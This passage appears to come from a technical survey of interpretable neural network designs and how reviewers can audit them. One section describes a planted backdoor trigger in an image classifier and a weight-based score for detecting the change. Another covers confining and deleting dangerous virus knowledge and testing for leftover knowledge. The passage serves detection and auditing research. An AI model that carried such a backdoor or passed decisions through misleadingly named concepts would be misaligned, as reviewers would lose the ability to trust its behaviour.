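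A builder can also convert a trained model by gradually flattening its Swish curve into a straight line. Pearce and colleagues did this to TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, using 400 million tokens. The final loss was about 0.05 nats higher than in a copy that kept its Swish curve and had the same extra training, and the gap was still shrinking.

Depth is a bigger problem than the amount of computation. Each bilinear layer doubles the maximum number of inputs that can be multiplied together, so 12 layers can produce products of 4,096 inputs. The last layer's eigenvectors explain its output in terms of the previous layer's outputs, which also need explaining.

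*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis et al., 2025) presents a way to simplify all the layers of a network together. The researchers tested it on a three-layer network that reads house numbers in photos. About 70% of the dimensions were unnecessary, and the first two layers were nearly linear, so the researchers could trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to recognizable digits. Analyzing each layer separately had not revealed this structure. The network was 85.4% accurate, compared with 87.3% for a ReLU network of the same depth.

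Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to be harder to explain fully. Nobody seems to have reverse-engineered even a bilinear language model the size of GPT-2 small. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* lists interpretability among the least developed uses of tensor methods.

### Comparing two versions of a network

A reviewer may want to know whether a new version of a model computes the same thing as an approved one. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for checking this from the weights alone, for networks made of bilinear layers and bilinear attention. The formula produces a score equivalent to running both networks on every possible input, weighted by a bell curve, and measuring how well the outputs agree. The score is 1 only if one network's output is always a fixed positive multiple of the other's. For instance,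 the functions x₁² − x₂² and x₁² score 0.58.

They tested the score on a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training. A network learned to read any photo with a small black diamond in the corner as a 9. The attack worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean photos stayed at 81%. They then measured how much more similar two saved copies of the network were when both came from before the attack, or both from after it, than when one came from each. Comparing outputs on clean photos gave a gap of 0.09. The new score gave 0.24, and 0.43 when restricted to the output for the digit 9.

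This would alert a reviewer to a change that ordinary tests miss and show which output is affected. It wouldn't reveal the black diamond, and it needs a trusted earlier version for comparison. Among language models, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues applied the score only to a two-layer model without MLP blocks.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

The router in a mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each token to a few small MLP blocks, learns along with the rest of the network, as *OTCE* (2024) describes. The layer's output is

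MoE(x) = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + …

where Eᵢ is an expert and gᵢ is the weight that the router gives it, which is zero for every expert it doesn't choose. Developers use these layers mainly because they allow a larger model for the same amount of computation. If each expert handled one subject, though, the router's choices would also give a reviewer a rough outline of what the model is doing.

Each expert in a routed layer is still dense. Suppose a builder divides the 16,384 neurons of the block from the first section into 64 experts of 256 neurons each, and the router picks four experts for each token. Only 1,024 neurons are then active for a given token, but each of them still reads all 4,096 inputs and writes to all 4,096 outputs. The active part has about 17 billion routes from inputs to outputs, down from 275 billion in the full block. The router can choose 635,376 different sets of four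 experts, each forming a different dense block, and a verifier would have to consider every set that the router might choose for the inputs in question.

There is some evidence that experts have cleaner neurons. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari et al., 2025) describes small networks trained on artificial data, much like the toy models of superposition. Features consistently overlapped less in the networks with experts than in dense networks with comparable loss. Experts also specialized in related groups of features when the starting weights encouraged it. It is not yet known whether these results hold for large transformers.

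*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tested how well single neurons in real language models could detect a given concept, using a score that penalizes both misses and false alarms. Neurons in experts often scored close to the maximum. Single neurons in dense models did much worse, and it took several of them to detect the same concept. The study concludes that routing makes neurons with one meaning more likely.

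Another explanation, raised in the audit of neurons, is that the router does some of the sorting before tokens reach an expert. A reviewer could check this by feeding an expert tokens that the router normally sends elsewhere. If its neurons then respond to unrelated text, their apparent single meaning depends on the router, and a prompt that causes misrouting could make the neurons respond to unrelated text in normal use.

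Smaller experts might make the routing more informative. At the extreme of one neuron per expert, choosing an expert would mean choosing a neuron. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) cites Monet, a 2025 design by Park, Ahn and colleagues that aims to give each expert a single meaning. The title of *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) instead attributes the single meaning to a token's path through the experts. But even if the router picked just one of 64 experts in each of 32 layers, there would be about 10⁵⁸ possible paths, so a reviewer could examine only the common ones.

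### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network, or KAN, has a separate learned curve on every connection. Each output of a layer is the sum of these curves:

yⱼ = fⱼ₁(x₁) + fⱼ₂(x₂) + …

A single layer is therefore an additive model like those used for proofs, and a reader can plot every part of it. Stacking layers lets the inputs interact. For example, one layer can compute s = x₁ + x₂ and t = x₁² + x₂², and the next can compute (s² − t)/2, which equals x₁x₂. If the inputs are physical measurements, a scientist who recognizes the curves as squares and straight lines can write the whole network as a formula. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (Alves and Vicente, 2026) states that the strongest evidence for KANs comes from scientific problems of this kind.

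Alves and Vicente tested whether the idea works for language by training a six-layer model with about 10 million parameters. They reconstructed all 884,736 curves in its KAN layers. Only 0.4% of the curves were inactive, and 88% were clearly not straight lines. Removing the least active 20% to 25% barely changed the loss, but removing a similar share of neurons from an ordinary MLP also had little effect.

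They then tried to match the 50 most active curves in each layer to simple formulas, such as a cubic or an S-shaped curve. How well this worked depended mostly on how flexible the curves were allowed to be.

| Grid size (flexibility of the curves) | Loss | Active curves that fit a simple formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.288 | 97% |
| 5 | 0.312 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.371 | 13% |

At grid size 2, every curve is a mixture of the same six basic shapes, so most of them were likely to be simple anyway. Even before training, about 63% fitted one of the formulas. Training did make the curves simpler, but this result doesn't extend to KANs in general.

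Even a good fit may not tell a reviewer much. The curves in the scientific examples connect named quantities, but in a language model they connect coordinates of the residual stream, which don't necessarily mean anything. A reviewer can therefore know the exact curve without knowing what its inputs and outputs represent.

KANs are also slower and less accurate. The audited model took about twice as long to generate text as a somewhat larger SwiGLU model, which had a loss of 0.276. At 125 million parameters, a version in which each curve is a tiny neural network had a loss about 0.23 nats higher than an ordinary transformer's. The largest model tested had 286 million parameters and shared curves between groups of units. It needed 5% more bits per byte of text than SwiGLU and ran at little more than half the speed. Some of the grouped versions matched ordinary models on small language benchmarks,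 but they lack the separate curve for each connection that made KANs attractive to read.

### Networks that convert to code

Friedman, Wettig and Chen went furthest towards readable weights. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), they trained transformers that can be converted exactly into Python code. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains their first constraint, which divides the residual stream into variables, each with its own coordinates. One variable might hold the current token and another its position.

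Each attention head reads chosen variables and follows a matching rule, such as "find every position with the same token". It then copies a value from one matching position or adds up values from all of them. Each MLP becomes a lookup table. The network starts with weighted mixtures of the possible rules and variables, and training gradually concentrates the weight on one option for each choice. A program can then convert the trained network to code.

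*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) retested the method on nine small tasks, counting an answer as correct only if every symbol in it was right. The table shows the best programs for five of the tasks, before and after the researchers tried to improve them.

| Task | Correct symbols, before | Correct answers, before | Correct answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|
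| Count how often each value occurs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sort a list | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.4% | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| Rank values by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% | 57.6% |
| Add numbers of one or two digits | 75.1% | 2.7% | 76.3% |

The ranking result after the changes comes from a different test set and from the network before it was converted to code, so the real improvement may be smaller.

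Readable code made it possible to explain an error in the counting program. The program got every test example right, but a search for counterexamples found that it answered 6 when the input contained seven copies of the number 4. The code showed that the program counted all seven copies correctly, but its list of possible answers stopped at 6 because no training example had needed a 7. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts, trained five new networks, and tested them on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven values. Every answer was correct, which establishes that the networks are right on those inputs but not on longer ones.

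The ranking program was much harder to understand. It has over 2,000 lines of code and 96 attention and MLP components. For one input, Lee and colleagues traced a wrong answer to a correct count. The last step multiplies each variable by learned decimal weights and adds up the results, and these weights favoured the wrong value. This step is still a dense layer, so the conversion keeps part of the original difficulty. The researchers explained individual errors but never recovered the full ranking method.

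Training is the other weakness. In one addition run, the network was 90.5% accurate while it could still mix options, but the code extracted at that point was only 14.2% accurate. Friedman and colleagues had already found that training often fails to find programs that a person could write by hand, especially for longer inputs. The time needed for proofs also grows quickly with input length. Checking one program on inputs of length seven took about 100 minutes, and at length eight the solver hadn't finished after eight hours, so Lee and colleagues ran the program on every input instead.

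### Choosing among the designs

| Design | Largest model tested | Performance against a standard network | What a reviewer can read without running data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax Linear Unit | 50 billion parameters | About equal | Little more than in an ordinary block |
| Bilinear layer | About 500 million parameters, or 1.1 billion by conversion | Equal, or up to 6% more training | Which input patterns raise or lower a chosen output |
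| Mixture of experts | 35 billion parameters in Goodfire's audit | Comparable in toy models | The router's weights, but not what the experts do |
| KAN | 286 million parameters with shared curves | 5% more bits per byte | The curve on each connection, if curves aren't shared |
| Transformer Program | Up to six layers on small tasks | No matched comparison | The code, except for what the final weights mean |

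For a new language model, bilinear layers seem the best choice of these, because they give up almost no performance and give each MLP block an exact formula. The builder would still need a way to find meaningful directions in the residual stream. A mixture of experts makes sense if the builder wants its efficiency anyway, but its neurons must still be checked like any others.

KANs and Transformer Programs suit small networks whose inputs already have names. For the bank, a one-layer KAN would work much like the additive models described earlier, while a bilinear layer could also represent an interaction between income and debt. A Transformer Program makes sense mainly when the reviewer can run it on every possible input, which would rule it out for applicants described by 20 detailed numbers.

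## Routing predictions through named concepts and separate modules

The last two sections described ways to change the dense layer itself, by removing most of its weights or giving it a different formula. A builder can also leave the dense layers as they are and restrict the paths between them. Some designs make each prediction pass through quantities that represent named concepts. Others divide the network into modules with few connections between them. A reviewer then knows where to look, but each dense part is as hard to analyze as before.

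### Concept bottlenecks

Koh and colleagues proposed the best-known design of this kind in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). It has two stages:

c = φ(x), then y = ψ(c)

The first stage, φ, is an ordinary network that turns the input x into a list c of concept scores. People choose and name the concepts in advance. The second stage, ψ, predicts the answer y from these scores alone. Every training example needs a label for each concept as well as for the answer.

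Suppose the bank receives payslips, statements and letters instead of a neat table of numbers. φ reads them and scores three concepts from 0 to 1, and ψ computes

score = −0.5 + 2 × (stable job) − 3 × (heavy debt) + 1 × (good repayment record)

One applicant gets concept scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, for a weighted total of −0.4, so the bank refuses the loan. A loan officer sees that "heavy debt" decided the case, checks the file and finds that the applicant cleared the debt last month. The officer changes that score to 0, the total rises to 2.0, and the bank approves the loan.

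A reviewer can read all of ψ and even prove that a higher "heavy debt" score never helps an applicant. But φ is still a dense network, and reading ψ would not reveal whether φ bases that score on the letterhead of the bank statements.

### Leakage

The officer's correction works properly only if each score represents the concept it is named after. A score often also carries other information, a failure called leakage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "sports" score that also encodes gender.

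In the bank's case, φ might learn that people in one postcode repay more reliably. It might then give two applicants with equally heavy debts different debt scores, 0.8 and 0.6. If their other scores match, their totals are −0.4 and 0.2, so the bank refuses the first and accepts the second. Postcode has decided the outcome, even though it isn't on the list of concepts. This tends to happen when training adjusts φ to improve the final answer, especially if the list omits something the answer depends on.

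The simplest test for leakage is to round every concept score to 0 or 1 and measure how much accuracy falls. After rounding, both applicants get −0.5. The drop in accuracy can overstate the leakage, because rounding also discards genuine uncertainty about the concepts. A more direct test is to train one model to predict the postcode from the concept scores and another to predict it from the true concept labels. The scores are leaking information about the postcode if the first model is more accurate than the second.

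*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general requirement that fixing the concepts should fix the output. A builder can check for a path around the bottleneck by changing the input while holding φ's scores constant and seeing whether the output changes. To check for leakage through the scores, the builder can change only the postcode in an applicant's file, which leaves the true concepts unchanged, and again see whether the output changes.

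Barbiero and colleagues also require a score to move in the same direction as a person's judgement; for example, enlarging an apple in a photo should raise its "size" score. Checking names on new data this way is convenient because it needs no new labels. The bank could take files from a region it has never served, increase the debts in them and see whether the "heavy debt" score rises.

The strictest remedy for leakage, which Koh and colleagues tested, is to train ψ on the true concept labels instead of φ's scores. ψ then can't learn to use the extra information in the scores, but it may handle φ's mistakes badly because its training data didn't include them. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 when the model is in use also helps, since three rounded concepts have only eight possible combinations. Even then, φ could classify the same debt as heavy more often in one postcode than in another.

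### How Steerling splits its output

No list of concepts covers everything a language model needs, so a language model with a strict bottleneck would lose a lot. Guide Labs tried a looser version in Steerling-8B, the largest model of this type. It trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens and announced it in February 2026 (*Steerling-8B*). The company sells a platform that runs on the instruction-tuned version (*Introducing Clarity*). Most of the evidence below comes from the scaling paper by Madsen and colleagues, which Guide Labs staff wrote and the company first released in June 2026.

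Steerling has 32 layers of attention and ordinary gated MLP blocks. It is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens within blocks of 64 instead of writing strictly from left to right. The concept module comes after the last layer and splits the final vector h into three parts:

h = k + u + r

The first part, k, is a sum of vectors, one for each of 33,732 known concepts, whose names existed before training. Each vector is multiplied by its concept's activation, which is between 0 and 1. The second part, u, is a similar sum over 101,196 concepts that the model discovers during training. The third part, r, is the remainder. In the final version, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts can be active on each token.

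The last step that turns h into token scores is linear, so each token's score splits in the same way:

score = w·k + w·u + w·r

where w is the list of output weights for that token. Suppose a concept for mortgages adds 1.5 to the score of "deposit" at full strength. If its activation is 0.8, it contributes 1.2.

To label the training text, Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million short passages. It grouped the 14 million distinct tags into concepts and trained a smaller model to label everything else. Each label means that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, without giving the token. Training therefore combines the activations on the passage's masked tokens:

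passage score = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 give 0.93, so one strongly active token is enough.

To limit leakage, training at first replaces the model's predicted concepts with the labelled ones, then gradually mixes in the predictions. In a smaller test model, Madsen and colleagues compared two endings to this phase, one that still used labels half the time and one that used none. A language model rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens that the concept's vector promotes most. The rating reached about 3.7 out of 5 with labels half the time, but stalled near 2.6 without them, although both versions predicted text equally well.

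### How much goes through the remainder

The module calculates the remainder as r = h − k − u, so k, u and r always add up to h, even if the concept activations are random. The exact sum is therefore no evidence that the activations represent the concepts they are named after. That match has to come from training, which rewards activations that agree with the labels and randomly drops the remainder so that the model relies on it less.

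*Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) describes Steerling as a residual model, meaning that part of the signal, the remainder, bypasses the concepts. The claim in Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* that the module "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts" is therefore too strong. Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder. When they removed it from the smaller test model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, fell from about 36% to 31%, compared with 25% for guessing.

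In Steerling-8B, the remainder makes up about 12% of the sum of the absolute contributions to a token's score, and 11% after instruction tuning. These figures make the concepts look more complete than they are, partly because discovered concepts count as concepts even though nobody chose their meaning. Using absolute values can also understate the remainder's effect when other contributions cancel. If the known concepts contribute 2, the discovered ones −1.5 and the remainder 0.5, the remainder's share is 0.5/4, or 12.5%, even though it supplies half of the token's final score of 1.

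The individual concepts are also less separate than the formula suggests. Madsen and colleagues say the module avoids superposition because each concept has its own vector, but 33,732 vectors can't all be perpendicular in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the discovered concepts share only 256 dimensions to save memory. Different combinations of concepts can therefore add up to the same vector, and training determines which combination the vector is attributed to.

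A training penalty discourages overlap between the known and discovered parts, but it detects only linear relationships. If one part contains a number x that is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the other contains x², the penalty is zero even though x determines x². After instruction tuning, the measured overlap rose from 1.5 to 2.9, so the two parts became less separate even by this measure.

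A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* raises the broader worry that rewarding a model for matching concept labels might make it look interpretable without the concepts driving its decisions. The additive design partly addresses this, because a concept's contribution is part of the token's score. But the dense layers could still make a decision for an unnamed reason and pass the result on through a concept with a harmless name.

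### Steerling against ordinary models

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The table gives average scores in percent, and the two columns cover different tests.

| Model | Base model, seven tests | Instruction-tuned, six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
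| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model is about 11% below the average of the others, and the instruction-tuned model about 26% below. These gaps don't show how much the concept module lowers performance, because Steerling also had less training and LLaDA is the only other diffusion model in the comparison.

The scaling experiments are a fairer test. Madsen and colleagues trained small diffusion and ordinary left-to-right models of up to about 5 billion parameters, with and without the module. They found that the module's effect on loss doesn't get worse with scale. For diffusion models, ten times as much compute lowered the loss by about 11% without the module and 15% with it.

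The steeper improvement is partly an artefact. The list of concepts has the same length at every model size, so the concept module takes up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters but only 4% of Steerling's. This puts the small models with concepts at a disadvantage that shrinks as they grow. The largest of the small training runs also used about 1/250 of Steerling's compute, and there is no matching model without concepts to compare Steerling with. Extrapolating from the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 nats for Steerling, but the measured loss was 2.72. The evidence that concepts modestly worsen performance at small scale is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact figure at 8 billion parameters.

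The paper also reports that interpretability improves with scale, with the concepts' share of the output rising towards 100%, but that limit depends on which curve is fitted. A curve based on compute alone has a ceiling of 100%. One that treats model size and training data separately fits the diffusion results better and levels off at about 86%. If the second curve is right, even a larger model of this design would have a remainder of at least about 14%.

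Barbiero and colleagues argue that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an avoidable result of how models are designed, and they report interpretable language models that perform as well as opaque ones. They may be right, but Steerling's designers had to keep an uninterpreted path to avoid a large loss of capability.

### What Steerling's concepts can tell a reviewer

Almost all of the known concepts describe what a text is about. The list includes about 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and only 8 related to alignment. A concept for fraud could show that an answer discusses fraud, but that wouldn't show that the model is deceiving its user.

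A reviewer has to work out names for the discovered concepts afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* does this by finding the tokens that each concept's vector promotes most. As with neurons, a name that fits the strongest examples may not fit the rest.

The labels are also less reliable on new text. A language model rated the relevance of the concepts on a scale from 1 to 5. Those assigned to the original sample averaged 3.5, while those the labelling model predicted for passages it hadn't seen averaged 2.9. Steerling learned its concepts from that labelling model, so they may have the same errors. Tests with human reviewers, which a later section covers, can check whether the concept names make sense to people, but not whether each activation is right.

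A reviewer can also test a concept by adding its vector inside the network and checking whether the text changes accordingly. At first, roughly a third of the concepts, typically less common ones, never became active however strongly the researchers pushed them. Steerling improved after training on such interventions. Steering it then expressed concepts more strongly than asking the earlier version for them in the prompt (1.25 versus 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 2, as scored by a language model), but the text was worse (1.06 versus 1.59 for quality on the same scale).

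Even a perfect set of concepts would leave the 32 layers before the module unexplained. Madsen and colleagues write that their definition of interpretability is "not a global claim about every neuron or attention head." In Steerling, a reviewer can see that a concept raised the score of a word, but not how the dense layers computed that concept's activation.

### Channels with prototypes

Other designs restrict paths throughout the network instead of only at the end. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) replaces attention with 32 channels in each layer. Each channel has a prototype, a list of numbers learned in training. A token writes mainly to the channels whose prototypes it resembles, and later tokens read mainly from the channels that match them.

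Each channel stores a weighted average of what earlier tokens wrote. The weight of a token n positions back is proportional to βⁿ multiplied by how well that token matches the prototype. Each channel has its own β, learned in training. With β = 0.5, βⁿ is 0.125 for a token three positions back. With β = 0.99, it is still 0.37 for a token 100 positions back. A reviewer can therefore tell from β whether a channel tracks the last few words or the general subject.

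Each channel averages everything that tokens write to it, so mixing unrelated subjects in one channel blurs them. Yordanov and colleagues find that this tends to make channels specialize in concepts such as "woman", and that editing a channel can change how the model handles that channel's concept with little effect on other text.

The largest Prototype Transformer, with 12 layers, reached a perplexity of 29.5, compared with 25.8 for a similar model with standard attention. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so the gap in loss is about 0.13 nats. A judge model nevertheless rated the Prototype Transformer's writing higher, by a margin that corresponds to winning about 57% of direct comparisons. The Prototype Transformer has more difficulty with long texts. A smaller version with a context of 2,048 tokens had a perplexity of 83.0, compared with 61.9 for attention.

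The MLP blocks remain fully dense, so they can combine the channels' contents in ways the prototypes don't show. A prototype also doesn't fully describe its own channel. It determines which tokens write to the channel, but each token writes a vector that can encode much more than one concept. People also name the channels after training. A channel that responds to women in the training text might respond to something else in medical records, so a reviewer would have to test the name again on those records.

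### Separate streams for attention and MLP blocks

*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) divides the residual stream in two. Attention writes only to a token stream, which starts with the input tokens, and MLP blocks write only to a context stream, which starts at zero. A reviewer can then remove either stream and measure how much the loss rises. Removing the token stream raised the loss by 36%, and removing the context stream raised it by 9.5%.

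The design also limits how attention heads exchange information. With full separation, each of the six heads has its own 86 coordinates and can't mix them with the other heads' coordinates, and the MLP blocks follow the same division. The recommended form lets heads exchange information through a 6 × 6 table of numbers, whereas a dense table would be 516 × 516, or about 266,000 numbers. A person can read the 36 numbers to see which heads pass information to which.

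| Attention | MLP blocks | Loss (nats) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 2.42 | – |
| 6 × 6 table (recommended) | Dense | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Separate heads | Dense | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Separate heads | Separate | 2.62 | 7.9% |

The 8% increase in loss, or 0.20 nats, means that the typical probability of the correct token falls by about 18%. More than half of the increase comes from separating the MLP blocks. The recommended form leaves these blocks dense, which is partly why its loss increases less, but they are also the layers that are hardest to read.

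All four models in the table already have two streams, so the figures don't show the effect of dividing the residual stream, which raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67 in another experiment. The models have only about 29 million parameters and learned from grade-school teaching materials, and Kerce and Fox warn that performance may suffer more with larger models and more varied text.

The separation made some heads more specialized. With separate heads, one head attended most strongly to the word a pronoun referred to in 48% of cases, while heads in the dense model did so in 25% to 30%. But each stream is named only for the part of the network that writes to it. Attention and MLP blocks both read the sum of the two streams, so what an MLP block computes can still determine which words a head attends to.

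### Wiring a network from prior knowledge

In some fields, experts already know much about which quantities affect which others. Fortelny and Bock used such knowledge to design the networks in *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* (2020). Each hidden unit stands for a protein or gene, and each connection stands for a known regulatory interaction. Training sets the strength of the connections but can't add new ones.

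If no path leads from a gene to a protein's unit, that gene can't affect the unit, whatever the weights are. Similarly, the bank could build a module that takes only income and debt as inputs, and the reviewer could confirm from the wiring diagram that it doesn't use postcode directly. Income might still act as a partial stand-in for postcode, since the two are correlated.

Fortelny and Bock compared their networks with fully connected ones and with ones from which they had removed connections at random. Accuracy was broadly similar, so using the biological wiring sacrificed little accuracy. But accurate predictions don't show that this wiring is right, because a randomly wired network can also predict well, even though its units don't represent real proteins.

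The importance assigned to a unit can also be misleading. If two proteins carry the same information, the network may rely on one after one training run and on the other after the next. Fortelny and Bock reduced this problem by randomly switching off units during training, which spreads the weight over redundant units. A protein with many known connections can also look important just because more inputs reach it. To address this, they compared each network with one trained on artificial data in which every input was equally informative.

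These checks matter because a unit labelled with a protein's name computes whatever combination of its permitted inputs helps the prediction, not a measurement of the protein. In cells from another tissue, where the protein interacts differently, the wiring stays the same but the name may no longer describe what the unit represents.

### Training a network to form modules

When nobody knows the right wiring, training can look for modules itself. Liu, Gan and Tegmark, in *Seeing Is Believing* (2023), give every neuron a position in space and add a penalty for long connections:

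loss = task loss + λ × sum of |weight| × length

A weight of 0.5 across a distance of 4 adds the same penalty as a weight of 2 across a distance of 1. Training therefore favours few, short connections, and neurons that work together end up close to each other. On small tasks such as simple formulas, a person can often see separate modules in a diagram of the network. Kerce and Fox also cite work on modular training as evidence that such constraints can encourage readable structure.

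*Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha et al., 2024) assigns neurons to groups before training and penalizes weights between groups. In the paper's image classifiers, the groups learned smaller and more distinct circuits for different labels.

Dividing a network into modules can greatly reduce the computation needed for a proof if the modules are completely separate. Suppose a network has 300 unstable ReLU neurons, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states. If it consists of six modules of 50 neurons, each with its own inputs, and the output is the sum of their results, a verifier can find each module's maximum separately. That leaves at most 6 × 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 7 × 10¹⁵, and branch-and-bound usually needs to examine only a tiny fraction of them. A penalty seldom separates the modules completely, so the builder has to set the remaining connections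 between them to exactly zero and check how much accuracy the network loses.

Like the experts in a mixture-of-experts layer, each module may still be dense inside, and it has no name until somebody studies it.

### Gradient routing

Gradient routing lets the builder decide in advance which module learns what. Cloud and colleagues introduced it in *Gradient Routing* (2024). In ordinary training, each example adjusts every weight by a small step based on the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Gradient routing multiplies each step by a mask that depends on the example:

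change in weight = −(learning rate) × (mask) × (gradient)

Suppose a builder wants to confine knowledge of dangerous viruses to module B. For text about viruses, the mask is 1 for B's weights and 0 for all others, so only B learns from it. For other text, the rest of the network learns as usual. After training, the builder can delete B before releasing the model.

Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress and reconstruct handwritten digits, confining the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the compressed representation and 5 to 9 to the other. They also used the method to remove knowledge of a chosen subject from language models. The labels didn't have to be complete, because once a module had begun to specialize, it tended to absorb what the network learned from related unlabelled examples. This is useful for large training sets, where a filter will always miss some dangerous text.

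The mask controls only which weights learn from an example. Information can still flow between modules when the network runs, and the other modules can still learn from unlabelled text about viruses. The name "virus module" therefore describes what the builder intended, and a test is needed to show that it is accurate.

Deleting the module and asking the model questions about viruses is only a first test, because the model can fail to answer while keeping knowledge that a little retraining would restore. A stronger test is to retrain the reduced model on a small amount of virus text and compare its learning speed with that of a model that was never trained on the subject. If the reduced model learns much faster, some of the knowledge probably remained in its other dense layers. The reviewer should repeat the test on related subjects, such as bacteria or laboratory methods, because nobody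 defined exactly which knowledge the module was supposed to hold.

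## Adding an analyzable substitute to a network that is already trained

Most of the designs described so far have to be chosen before training, but most networks that people need to analyze are ordinary dense ones. If retraining from scratch is too expensive, the builder can train a second network to replace part of the first, or rewrite the existing weights as a combination of simpler parts. The analysis then applies to the substitute, so the builder has to show how closely it matches the original network.

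### Transcoders and sparse autoencoders

Transcoders and sparse autoencoders use the same formula:

z = φ(Ex + b), then output = Fz + c

x is a vector from inside the model, and z is the list of feature activations, which is usually many times longer than x. E, F, b and c are weights and biases learned in training. A sparse autoencoder's output should match x, while a transcoder's output should match MLP(x). After training, a language model usually labels each feature by summarizing the texts that activate it.

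The function φ helps keep most of z at zero. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) describes the versions used for three families of open models. The replacement networks for GPT-2 use ReLU, with a training penalty on active features. Those for Google's Gemma models use JumpReLU, which sets everything below a threshold to zero, and those for Llama use TopK, which keeps only the k largest values. If the weighted sums are 5, 3, 0.4 and −2, ReLU leaves three features active, JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 leaves two, and TopK with k = 1 leaves one.

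### How large the error is

Researchers who trace a single prompt usually correct the substitute's errors. They run the original model, record its attention patterns and the difference between each MLP block's output and the transcoder's, and add those differences to the transcoders' outputs. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the corrected version reproduces the original exactly on that prompt because the corrections supply whatever the transcoders missed. An exact match is therefore no evidence that the features are right, since a transcoder with random weights would also match if corrected in the same way.

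Without corrections, the match can be poor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a test of cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to later layers as well as their own. When these transcoders replaced all of a language model's MLP blocks, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the prompts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment on GPT-4 in which a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features replaced a single layer's activations. The loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

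Other results are better, but they come from narrower tests or different kinds of model. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement model with 0.6 billion parameters was tested on a narrow set of prompts and agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLP blocks of an image generator without corrections and produced similar but not identical pictures. The normalized squared error, which is 0 for a perfect copy, was at most 0.011 for the transcoders that handle text and between 0.04 and 0.30 for those that handle images. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), substitutes for the attention and MLP blocks explained more than 60% of the variation in each block's output.

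These figures vary too much for a builder to rely on a published one, so the builder should measure the error without corrections, on the kind of input the reviewer is asking about. Corrections can also account for most of a published circuit's behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes interpreted circuits of sparse autoencoder features with a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning they reproduced about a fifth of the behaviour. Removing the corrections, called error terms, from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

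### What a transcoder adds to the neurons

A substitute can match an MLP block's output without matching how that output depends on the input. For example, f(x) = x and g(x) = 1 agree at x = 1, but raising x changes only f. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tests for this by comparing the slopes of transcoders with those of the MLP blocks they imitate. A transcoder for Gemma 3 4B scored only about 0.3, on a scale where 1 means that the slopes agree up to an overall factor.

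Nearly all of this agreement came from features that copy a single neuron. These neuron features alone scored about 0.3, and the rest of the transcoder scored about 0.05. Across 13 transcoders, neuron features were a minority of the features but made up around half of the activations in late layers. They also seem to matter for performance. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the neuron features involved in addition lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

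Most other features changed when the researchers retrained the transcoder with a different random seed. In a transcoder with a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared, close to the 20,480 poles of the neurons in that layer. In this type of transcoder, many of the features that didn't match neurons had moved little from their random starting weights. A feature that depends on the random seed may still have a sensible label, but a reviewer shouldn't assume the model uses that feature.

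Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a substitute from the block's own neurons by keeping only the strongest activations and training one linear correction to the block's output. With this substitute, the model's predictions were closer to the original model's than with a transcoder, although the substitute reproduced the block's output less accurately. Some of what transcoders capture therefore seems to have little effect on the model's behaviour.

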